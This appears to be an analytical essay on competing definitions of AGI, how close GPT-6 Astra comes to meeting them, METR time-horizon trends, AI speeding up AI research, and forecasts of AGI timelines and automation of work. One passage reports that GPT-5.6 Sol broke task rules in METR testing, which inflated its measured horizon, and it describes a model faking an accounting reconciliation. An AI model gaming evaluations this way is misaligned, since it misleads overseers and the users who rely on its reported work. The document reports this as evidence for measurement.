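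The equal weights are also a choice, and adding the points up can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% while storing no new memories at all, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this by changing how the scores are averaged. It uses an exponent $p$:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

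where $x_i$ is the share of the points that the model earned for ability $i$. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. Lower values of $p$ penalise uneven abilities more heavily. At $p = 0.5$ GPT-5 falls to 49%, and as $p$ approaches zero its score also goes to zero, because it earned nothing for storing memories. The same test results can thus put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI or nowhere near it, depending on how far a strength may make up for a weakness.

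### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

| Definition | What counts as success | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not met on the evidence so far |
| Morris and colleagues: Emerging AGI | At least matches an unskilled person across many tasks | Met |
| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | Reaches the median of skilled adults across many tasks | Undecided |
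| Hendrycks and colleagues | Scores 100% across ten abilities | No published score; 100% is unlikely |
| Fridman's question to Huang | Could build a company worth $1 billion | Undecided |
| Marcus and Brundage | Does eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Undecided |

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the page's tests of professional work. That was well ahead of the other models listed, but the page gives no human score for comparison. Anthropic published figures in November 2026 that allow a more direct comparison. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, Astra did at least as well as a human professional about 21% of the time. Freelance projects are only one part of the economy, and counting physical work, such as nursing or plumbing, would make the charter's threshold of "most" work even harder to reach.

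Aguilera Briones reports that Morris and colleagues already placed the leading language models of their time at the Emerging AGI level, so Astra clearly qualifies for it. Competent AGI is harder to judge because most of OpenAI's results are percentages of tasks solved, which do not show how a skilled adult would have scored. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, has a human baseline, but it comes from members of the general public. Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI's own memory features and 62.7% with the standard one. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone and adds that it is "not claiming that it is AGI".

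Memory is the main obstacle to a full score of 100. Astra can keep notes during long programming jobs and search its earlier work, which might let it answer a question about yesterday's conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such aids as workarounds that conceal a missing ability. But their tasks test only whether the AI remembers, so whether Astra gets points for its notes may depend on how strict the grader is. A model that got no points for storing memories could score at most 90%.

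Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said that Astra could in theory build a billion-dollar company, but that "it's a hypothetical" until someone does it with an AI model (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Even a real example might not settle whether AGI has arrived, since investors in a boom might value a company at $1 billion simply because an AI runs it.

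Astra has made progress on some of the ten tasks. It learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels, although those games are far simpler than most video games. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. The judges would have to decide whether that counts as a Nobel-level discovery. OpenAI's launch results include no books or screenplays. If AI fails at both the book and screenplay tasks, it has to succeed at all eight others.

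Some of the launch figures also changed after publication. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's rate of invented answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back across saved copies of OpenAI's page. These changes do not affect the verdicts above, but they are a reason to prefer results from outside testers.

### Who is moving the goalposts

Within hours, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. That is a fair description of the post, which named the model, the chips and the number of further chips on the way. Huang had defined AGI before, but inconsistently. He accepted Fridman's test in March, and Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that he and Nvidia have also defined AGI as top-tier scores on professional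 exams. TechSpot (2026) reports that he called the milestone senseless in August.

Forrester, a consultancy that sells research on AGI, makes the opposite complaint, that sceptics keep raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. It says that Marcus helped to write the definition based on a well-educated adult and then shifted the debate to his ten tasks, but the bet containing those tasks predates the definition by ten months. Forrester has a better point about the tasks' difficulty, since very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-level screenplay. Marcus (2022) had also set a lower bar in a bet he offered Elon Musk, which required only three tasks out of five.

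Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but they did not say that AI must pass their test to be AGI. Others have used the list as a minimum requirement. Roytburg presents it as a practical version of the well-educated-adult standard, and Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told her that by that standard AGI has clearly not arrived. His own experiment also involved an older model, GPT-5.6, which took three hours under his supervision to move his music playlists from one service to another.

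Forrester's own definition is easier to meet. In August 2025 it described a first stage, "competent AGI", in which a system learns, collaborates and builds its own tools. In September 2026 it announced that Astra had reached this stage. But a system at this stage only has to work well within one domain under close supervision, so it doesn't have to be general.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the people announcing AGI have changed its meaning. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in new situations, but some researchers and companies now use it for high test scores. They also argue that a system can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to detect. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even among pictures they had never seen, but nobody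 concluded that the pigeons could reason about people. In a more recent study, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human judges did. When the evidence was thin, however, the humans tended to hold back, while the models still rated the sources confidently.

This objection is strongest where the test differs from real use. A company checking an invoice for 40 chairs may not care whether the model reasons like a clerk, but it will care if the model confidently approves the invoice when the delivery record is missing. The objection is weaker when a model does something nobody has done before. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed AI's mathematical proofs as mostly fast recombination of known techniques, often applied to obscure problems. AI has since solved famous problems, which makes that explanation much harder to defend.

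Changing a test is reasonable if systems can pass it without the ability it was meant to measure. Outsiders can trust the change more when the testers have said in advance what a pass would mean. ARC Prize did this when it launched ARC-AGI-3, saying that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

### Is there one general ability to measure?

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean a common factor behind performance on different mental tests. Charles Spearman proposed this factor in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Researchers measure it with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation among test-takers. In people, this combination typically explains 40–60% of the variation.

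Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the method to AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For 19 of them he had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He measured the strength of the common factor as

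$$\rho_1 = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \cdots + \lambda_5}$$

where each $\lambda$ is the amount of variation that one component captures, and $\lambda_1$ is the largest. The result was 90%.

Part of that figure reflects newer models being better at everything. To remove this effect, Krakauer looked at models released around the same time. The common factor explained 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. When he removed the general upward trend from all 19 models, the figure was also 77%. Krakauer thinks the factor weakened because AI companies stopped relying on the same approach of building ever larger models and began to specialise, for instance in step-by-step reasoning or tool use. He found signs of a second factor among later models, but he had only four of them, too few to confirm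 it.

These findings give only limited support to the idea that AI has no general ability. A share of 77% is still much higher than the figure for people, and it rests on very few models. Krakauer also reports that once he removed the common factor, the remaining scores tended to move in opposite directions, which he reads as a trade-off between skills. Some of this pattern comes from the calculation itself. When five tests contribute almost equally to the common factor, each model's remaining scores must nearly cancel out, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

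A common factor also describes how models differ from one another, so it cannot show whether any of them has reached a human level. Even models that all perform poorly could share a very strong common factor. When the factor is strong, a model's mathematics score is a good guide to its other scores, but it becomes a less reliable guide as the factor weakens. Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is therefore poor evidence that it can run an accounts department.

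### Whether AGI is a useful goal

Other critics think that better measurement would not solve the problem. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term makes it harder to choose good goals. A vague goal hides disagreement and lets researchers interpret almost any result as progress, since nothing would count as failure. Choosing what AGI should be good at also means deciding what is valuable, even when the choice looks technical. OpenAI's charter, for instance, puts economic value first, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see no good scientific or social reason to let that steer research. They also worry that a few large companies end up making these choices.

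They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and involve more disciplines and more of the people AI affects. For example, a research group could aim for a system that catches 99% of incorrect invoices, and everyone could see whether it succeeded.

One response to these problems is to define AGI better, as Morris and colleagues tried to do. Google DeepMind has continued that work with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a list of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a definition that avoids these problems, but they doubt it would help much. They argue that AGI appeals to people because it offers the whole field a single goal, and that the term now has utopian and dystopian associations that no careful definition can remove.

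Their case is about how research should be organised, but broad ambitions can also produce specific results. The companies pursuing AGI have built systems that prove theorems and write most of their own code, although nobody knows whether narrower goals would have produced these results sooner. The criticism applies better to public claims than to research. Brockman's phrase "AGI era" is much less informative than the statement that Astra did about a fifth of a set of freelance projects as well as a professional would.

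### What an AGI claim implies for jobs

Of the five definitions, only the one in OpenAI's charter is directly about work. If a system met it, employers could in principle use AI for most of what they now pay people to do, though the charter does not mention cost or who would be responsible for mistakes. The bar for Emerging AGI is much lower, and the chatbots of 2023 already met it. A billion-dollar company run by an AI would show that AI can run one business, but it would be little evidence that AI could replace a clerk who checks invoices at another company.

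Hendrycks and colleagues warn against using their score to predict automation, because it measures general thinking and leaves out specialised know-how. They use a separate term, Replacement AI, for an AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. An AI could score 100% and still cost more than a clerk who checks invoices, while one with a much lower score could take over the clerk's work, because the test includes abilities the job doesn't require, such as a sense of rhythm.

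The choice of definition can also change a forecast by decades. In a survey of AI experts that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

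## Forecasts of when AGI will come and what they rest on

People have been forecasting human-level AI since the field began, and many of their deadlines have passed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Both were wrong about the date. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

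Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). In more than a third of them, the predicted date was 15 to 25 years away, whatever decade the prediction was made in. Simon's prediction of twenty years falls within this range. The experts' predictions closely resembled both those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

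Sceptics have a poor record too. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, but Deep Blue, which had no general intelligence, beat the world champion in 1997. That same year an astrophysicist told *The New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go, which a program did 19 years later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent progress in mathematics, and that Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Fourteen months later OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that settles the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems that each carry a $1 million reward.

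Two recent reviews of AI forecasts seem to disagree. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed, including Hinton's on radiologists, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, did worst along with the general public. They predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

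The two lists contain different kinds of forecast. Most of Todd's concern test scores and revenue, while three of the four misses concern what happens to people's work. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. The Ledger counts a forecast as missed even if it comes true a year late, and five famous predictions are a tiny sample. Todd argued in a March 2025 essay that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the result favors his view, but he also lists his own errors, such as giving AI a 7% chance of solving a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

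### How METR measures a time horizon

Many current forecasts extend a trend in the time horizons of AI models, measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for two hours, and it usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

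METR's method, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a program can grade. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the work with the same instructions as the model. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. According to a review on emptysqua.re, people in the original study earned extra for speed or success and had to stop after eight hours.

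The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts success from the length of the task:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to do the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%.

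GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points determine the curve, with $\beta$ at about 0.56. The curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. At 99% reliability, the horizon is about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But the calculation shows how much requiring higher reliability can shorten the horizon.

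A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on the model for those.

The 50% horizon has grown enormously since 2019:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
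|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 hours or over 270, depending on scoring |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

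METR's March 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months. Growth has since been faster. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a more recent doubling time of 129 days, with a plausible range of 104 to 158. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports 3.6 months from METR's November 2026 update, along with the figure for Astra.

### From a working day to a working year

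A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year. A 2,000-hour task is 250 times as long as an eight-hour one, which is almost exactly eight doublings. That takes 32 months at four months per doubling and 56 months at seven. Models passed the eight-hour mark around the start of 2026, so the trend would reach a work-year in the second half of 2028 or the second half of 2030.

Requiring 80% success pushes those dates back. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times as long as its 80% horizon, so the 80% horizon needs nearly two and a half more doublings to reach the same length. Metavert reports that the trends for the two horizons run in parallel, so the ratio between them should stay about the same.

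| Starting from an eight-hour horizon at 50% | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000-hour task, 50% success | 8.0 | 32 months | 56 months |
| 2,000-hour task, 80% success | 10.4 | 42 months | 73 months |

If the trend holds, the stricter standard delays the forecast date by between ten months and a year and a half. The choice between the two doubling times matters more, because it moves the date by at least two years.

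The trend might also speed up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a common argument for this. Tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months both require planning, noticing mistakes and fixing them. Once a model can do these things, longer tasks should require few new skills, so each doubling in task length should come sooner than the one before. Similarly, a person who can run a three-month project can usually run a six-month one. The counterargument is that small misunderstandings have more time to build up during a long project, and a person working on one learns a great deal along the way.

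### What the trend leaves out

Even a model with a 2,000-hour horizon might not be able to do a year of somebody's job. METR warns against equating an eight-hour horizon with a day's work. Its human testers start each task with little context, like a new hire or a freelancer, while an experienced employee already knows the project and works faster. Real jobs also involve other people and much work that a program couldn't grade. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed greatly.

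*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published for METR on 20 November, tried to cover more of this ground by including longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The weekly horizon is therefore a good guide to what AI can do when success is easy to check, but a much weaker one for work that depends on judgement.

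The measurements have become less certain as models improve. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR has few very long tasks, and that for many of them it has only an estimate of how long a person would take. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the faster rate. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

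The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, the estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same.

Cheating has become another problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it measured a horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts that broke the rules counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes (eWeek, 2026). The lower figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to hand a set of accounts to a model, since a model that fakes a reconciliation hasn't done the work.

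None of this shows that progress has slowed. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. By March she thought her guess was much too low. Astra's horizon of a work week is already around 40 hours.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters have recently put more weight on a second kind of evidence: AI has begun to speed up its own development. Better models help researchers build the next models sooner, and those help even more. If this effect is strong enough, extending past trends gives dates that are too late. The speedup may also be limited, for example if good ideas become harder to find or if researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Whether automated researchers could also find methods that need less training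 data is a separate question.

The AI companies have published their own figures. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and the company measured the results itself.

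OpenAI's 46% is about half of what METR's time horizon suggests. If Astra has a 40-hour horizon and its success falls with task length as GPT-5's did, it should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks, according to METR's curve. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and researchers may give agents work they expect to be difficult. But the gap is consistent with METR's warning that its tasks are cleaner than real work.

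Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the 26% figure may be inaccurate, but the increase is still informative if the models rated both months in the same way.

Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, fed this figure into several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled what each researcher gets done. This conclusion assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful, since AI models can easily produce a lot of code. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him.

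The most thorough outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. METR found that an index combining many test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its staff guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

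Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR had limited the finding to well-specified tasks. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on some of the most important steps.

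The 80% figure is the weakest part. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the speed-up. But companies also use computing power to test ideas before the main training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more of it, because untested ideas are worth little. He uses a simple model:

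$$\text{progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research computing power})^{0.45}$$

In this model, doubling research labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and computing power doubles the rate of progress. Once Tadepalli counts the extra computing power, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half. One could reply that Anthropic bought the computing power because AI had made it more useful, so the speed-up should still be credited to AI. But the distinction between labour and computing power matters for a forecast, because a company can copy a model's labour almost for free, but has to pay for chips and wait for someone to make them.

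In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### The AI Futures Project's move back to 2027

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. The writers later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

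The group checks its predictions in public. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in the story, and they later raised this to about 75%. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers.

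In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* why the group was relying less on the time horizon. They pointed out that nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate programming, or whether any finite horizon would be. They preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolate from that.

In November the forecasts moved much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could then employ the best human researchers in the world. They give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be able to automate all office work. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given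 only even odds of the superhuman researcher before 2029.

METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With that number, the group's existing model of AI progress gave a median date of February 2027. Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent improvement in research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run) gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude does gave late 2027, and staff estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028.

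These forecasts do well on the four questions for telling a serious prediction from hype. The forecasters define their terms, give dates, explain their evidence and provide a record of their revisions. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks, because most of them draw on about a year of evidence from one company. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November was less than 4% in the group's model. The model may have been too cautious, or the 1.7 figure may be too high. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers and the same 80% share, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.3. With METR's main estimate and Tadepalli's smaller share, it would be less than 1.45.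 Either result would weaken the case for 2027.

Ten days after the forecast, METR reported that its staff found none of the tests designed by models useful. Deciding what is worth testing is close to what the group means by research taste, so this is evidence against a very early date. But it is only one task, and models have often gone from failing a kind of task to doing it well within a year.

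Others drew even stronger conclusions from METR's report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people, less than a year away, though he said the estimates might be wrong.

### What surveys of experts find

Surveys collect the views of many more people, including many who don't work for AI companies. The largest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the same researcher led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task by 2047, and of the full automation of labour by 2116. The first date comes from respondents who were asked about tasks, and the second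 from others who were asked about occupations. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation. Yet the two 50% dates are 69 years apart. The respondents may have pictured particular tasks when asked about tasks, and particular people, such as nurses or judges, when asked about occupations. The answers also change quickly. The date for every task moved 13 years closer in a single year, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047.

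Each survey respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Analysts draw a curve through each person's points and then combine the curves to get the published dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that both steps require judgement calls that affect those dates.

The December 2024 survey had more than 1,000 respondents. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. They were 28 years too late on a question about their own field. Their caution therefore deserves less weight than a survey of this size would normally get, though the error doesn't show that their dates for automating work are also too late, since proofs are much easier to check than most work.

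Another survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, questions the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025, and its experts include economists as well as computer scientists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The panelists disagree widely. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. The optimists expected half of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 to come from drugs that AI discovered, while the pessimists expected a tenth.

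Wladawsky-Berger also wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead predicted what share of their panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled the rapid scenario, and their average answer was 23%. Someone who is sure that progress will be rapid could still give a low number if they expect colleagues to disagree. The institute corrected its report after a reader pointed out the error.

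Short-term forecasts are easier to check. When Epoch AI compared a survey's predictions for 2025 with the results, the median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Many of the respondents were early in their AI careers and expected human-level AI by 2040. Predicting test scores one year ahead, as they did, is much easier than predicting when machines will do most jobs.

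### What interest rates can reveal

Investors, unlike survey respondents, can lose money if their forecasts are wrong, so Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked for evidence in a financial market. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, they argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would be high if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon.

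The reasoning begins with saving. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. When many people feel this way, lenders are scarce and borrowers are plentiful, so the real rate rises. The standard equation is

$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is how much people prefer to have things now, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption, and $\theta$ is how quickly extra money loses its value to someone who is getting richer. Suppose that $\rho$ is 1% and $\theta$ is 1. With normal growth of 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. If people came to expect growth of 10% a year, it would be 11%.

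Expecting a catastrophe has a similar effect. People who think AI may kill everyone have less reason to save for old age, so in the equation a 3% yearly risk of extinction adds about 3 percentage points to $\rho$. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect abundance, disaster or both, while low rates would suggest that they expect neither. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that countries where people expected faster growth tended to have higher real rates. They concluded from the low long-term rates of early 2023 that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades.

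Bond prices fall when interest rates rise, so an investor who is more confident than most that AGI is coming could bet against long-term bonds and profit when other investors come to agree. If enough wealthy people made this bet, rates would rise before most investors agreed.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect faster growth, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell and stayed lower for weeks, for ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected ones and corporate bonds. In a standard model of investors' behaviour, the fall means that investors had come to expect slower growth, or to see extreme outcomes, whether extinction or limitless abundance, as less likely.

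Other explanations are possible. A release moves prices only if it surprises investors, so an impressive model could lower yields if they had expected a better one. The equation also treats the whole country as one consumer, which leaves out who gets the money. If AI makes office workers afraid for their jobs, they may save more, which pushes rates down even if the economy grows faster. News about inflation or the central bank may have arrived in the same weeks, and with so few major releases, such coincidences matter. Bond traders may also not have thought much about AGI.

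Rising rates would be hard to interpret as well. Large government debts and corporate borrowing to build data centres both push rates up, even if no lender expects AGI. The evidence from 2023 and 2024 does make it hard to claim that investors as a group were betting on rapid, economy-wide growth from AI. But the AI models of those years were chatbots and early reasoning models, and the longest software tasks the best of them could complete take a person less than an hour.

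## The argument that enough data will automate most work

Time horizons show how fast AI models have improved at software tasks, but they don't explain why models should go on to learn accounting or law. The argument from data is that AI companies already have training methods that work, and that models are poor at most office work because nobody has gathered the data to teach them. On this view, gathering that data would be slow and expensive but would not take a scientific breakthrough.

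Douglas and Bricken made this argument in their May 2025 interview with Patel, and willdepue makes it in *A Stargate for Data*. Mechanize's three founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, set out their version in a series of essays in 2025. Their reasoning has five premises:

1. Tokens can represent most work.
2. Companies can collect or build the data they need.
3. Models trained on that data become competent across the whole job, including its rare cases.
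4. A model that is competent at the tasks can do the job.
5. Employers will then use the model in place of people.

The conclusion needs all five. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would give the conclusion a chance of only 33%. The authors don't all commit themselves to every premise:

| Premise | Douglas and Bricken | Mechanize's founders | willdepue |
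|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tokens | Assert it for office work, with physical work later | Assert it for work at a computer | Asserts it for nearly all work |
| 2. Data | Assert it | Qualify it: existing RL environments are crude | Qualifies it: much of the data is private or only in people's heads |
| 3. Competence | Assert it, one task at a time if necessary | Qualify it: models need far more varied practice | Asserts it, if the data covers the rare cases |
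| 4. Whole jobs | Assume it | Qualify it: the visible tasks are a small part of a job | Qualifies it: 99% of a job is not the whole job |
| 5. Replacement | Assert it because of the cost of salaries | Qualify it: jobs change first and disappear late | Assumes it |

Douglas and Bricken's version is the boldest. Bricken said that AI would automate office work even if developers had to give the model training data for every task. This makes the third premise much easier to defend, because the model doesn't have to apply what it learned from one task to another. But the argument then depends more on the second premise, since somebody has to supply data even for tasks that come up once a year.

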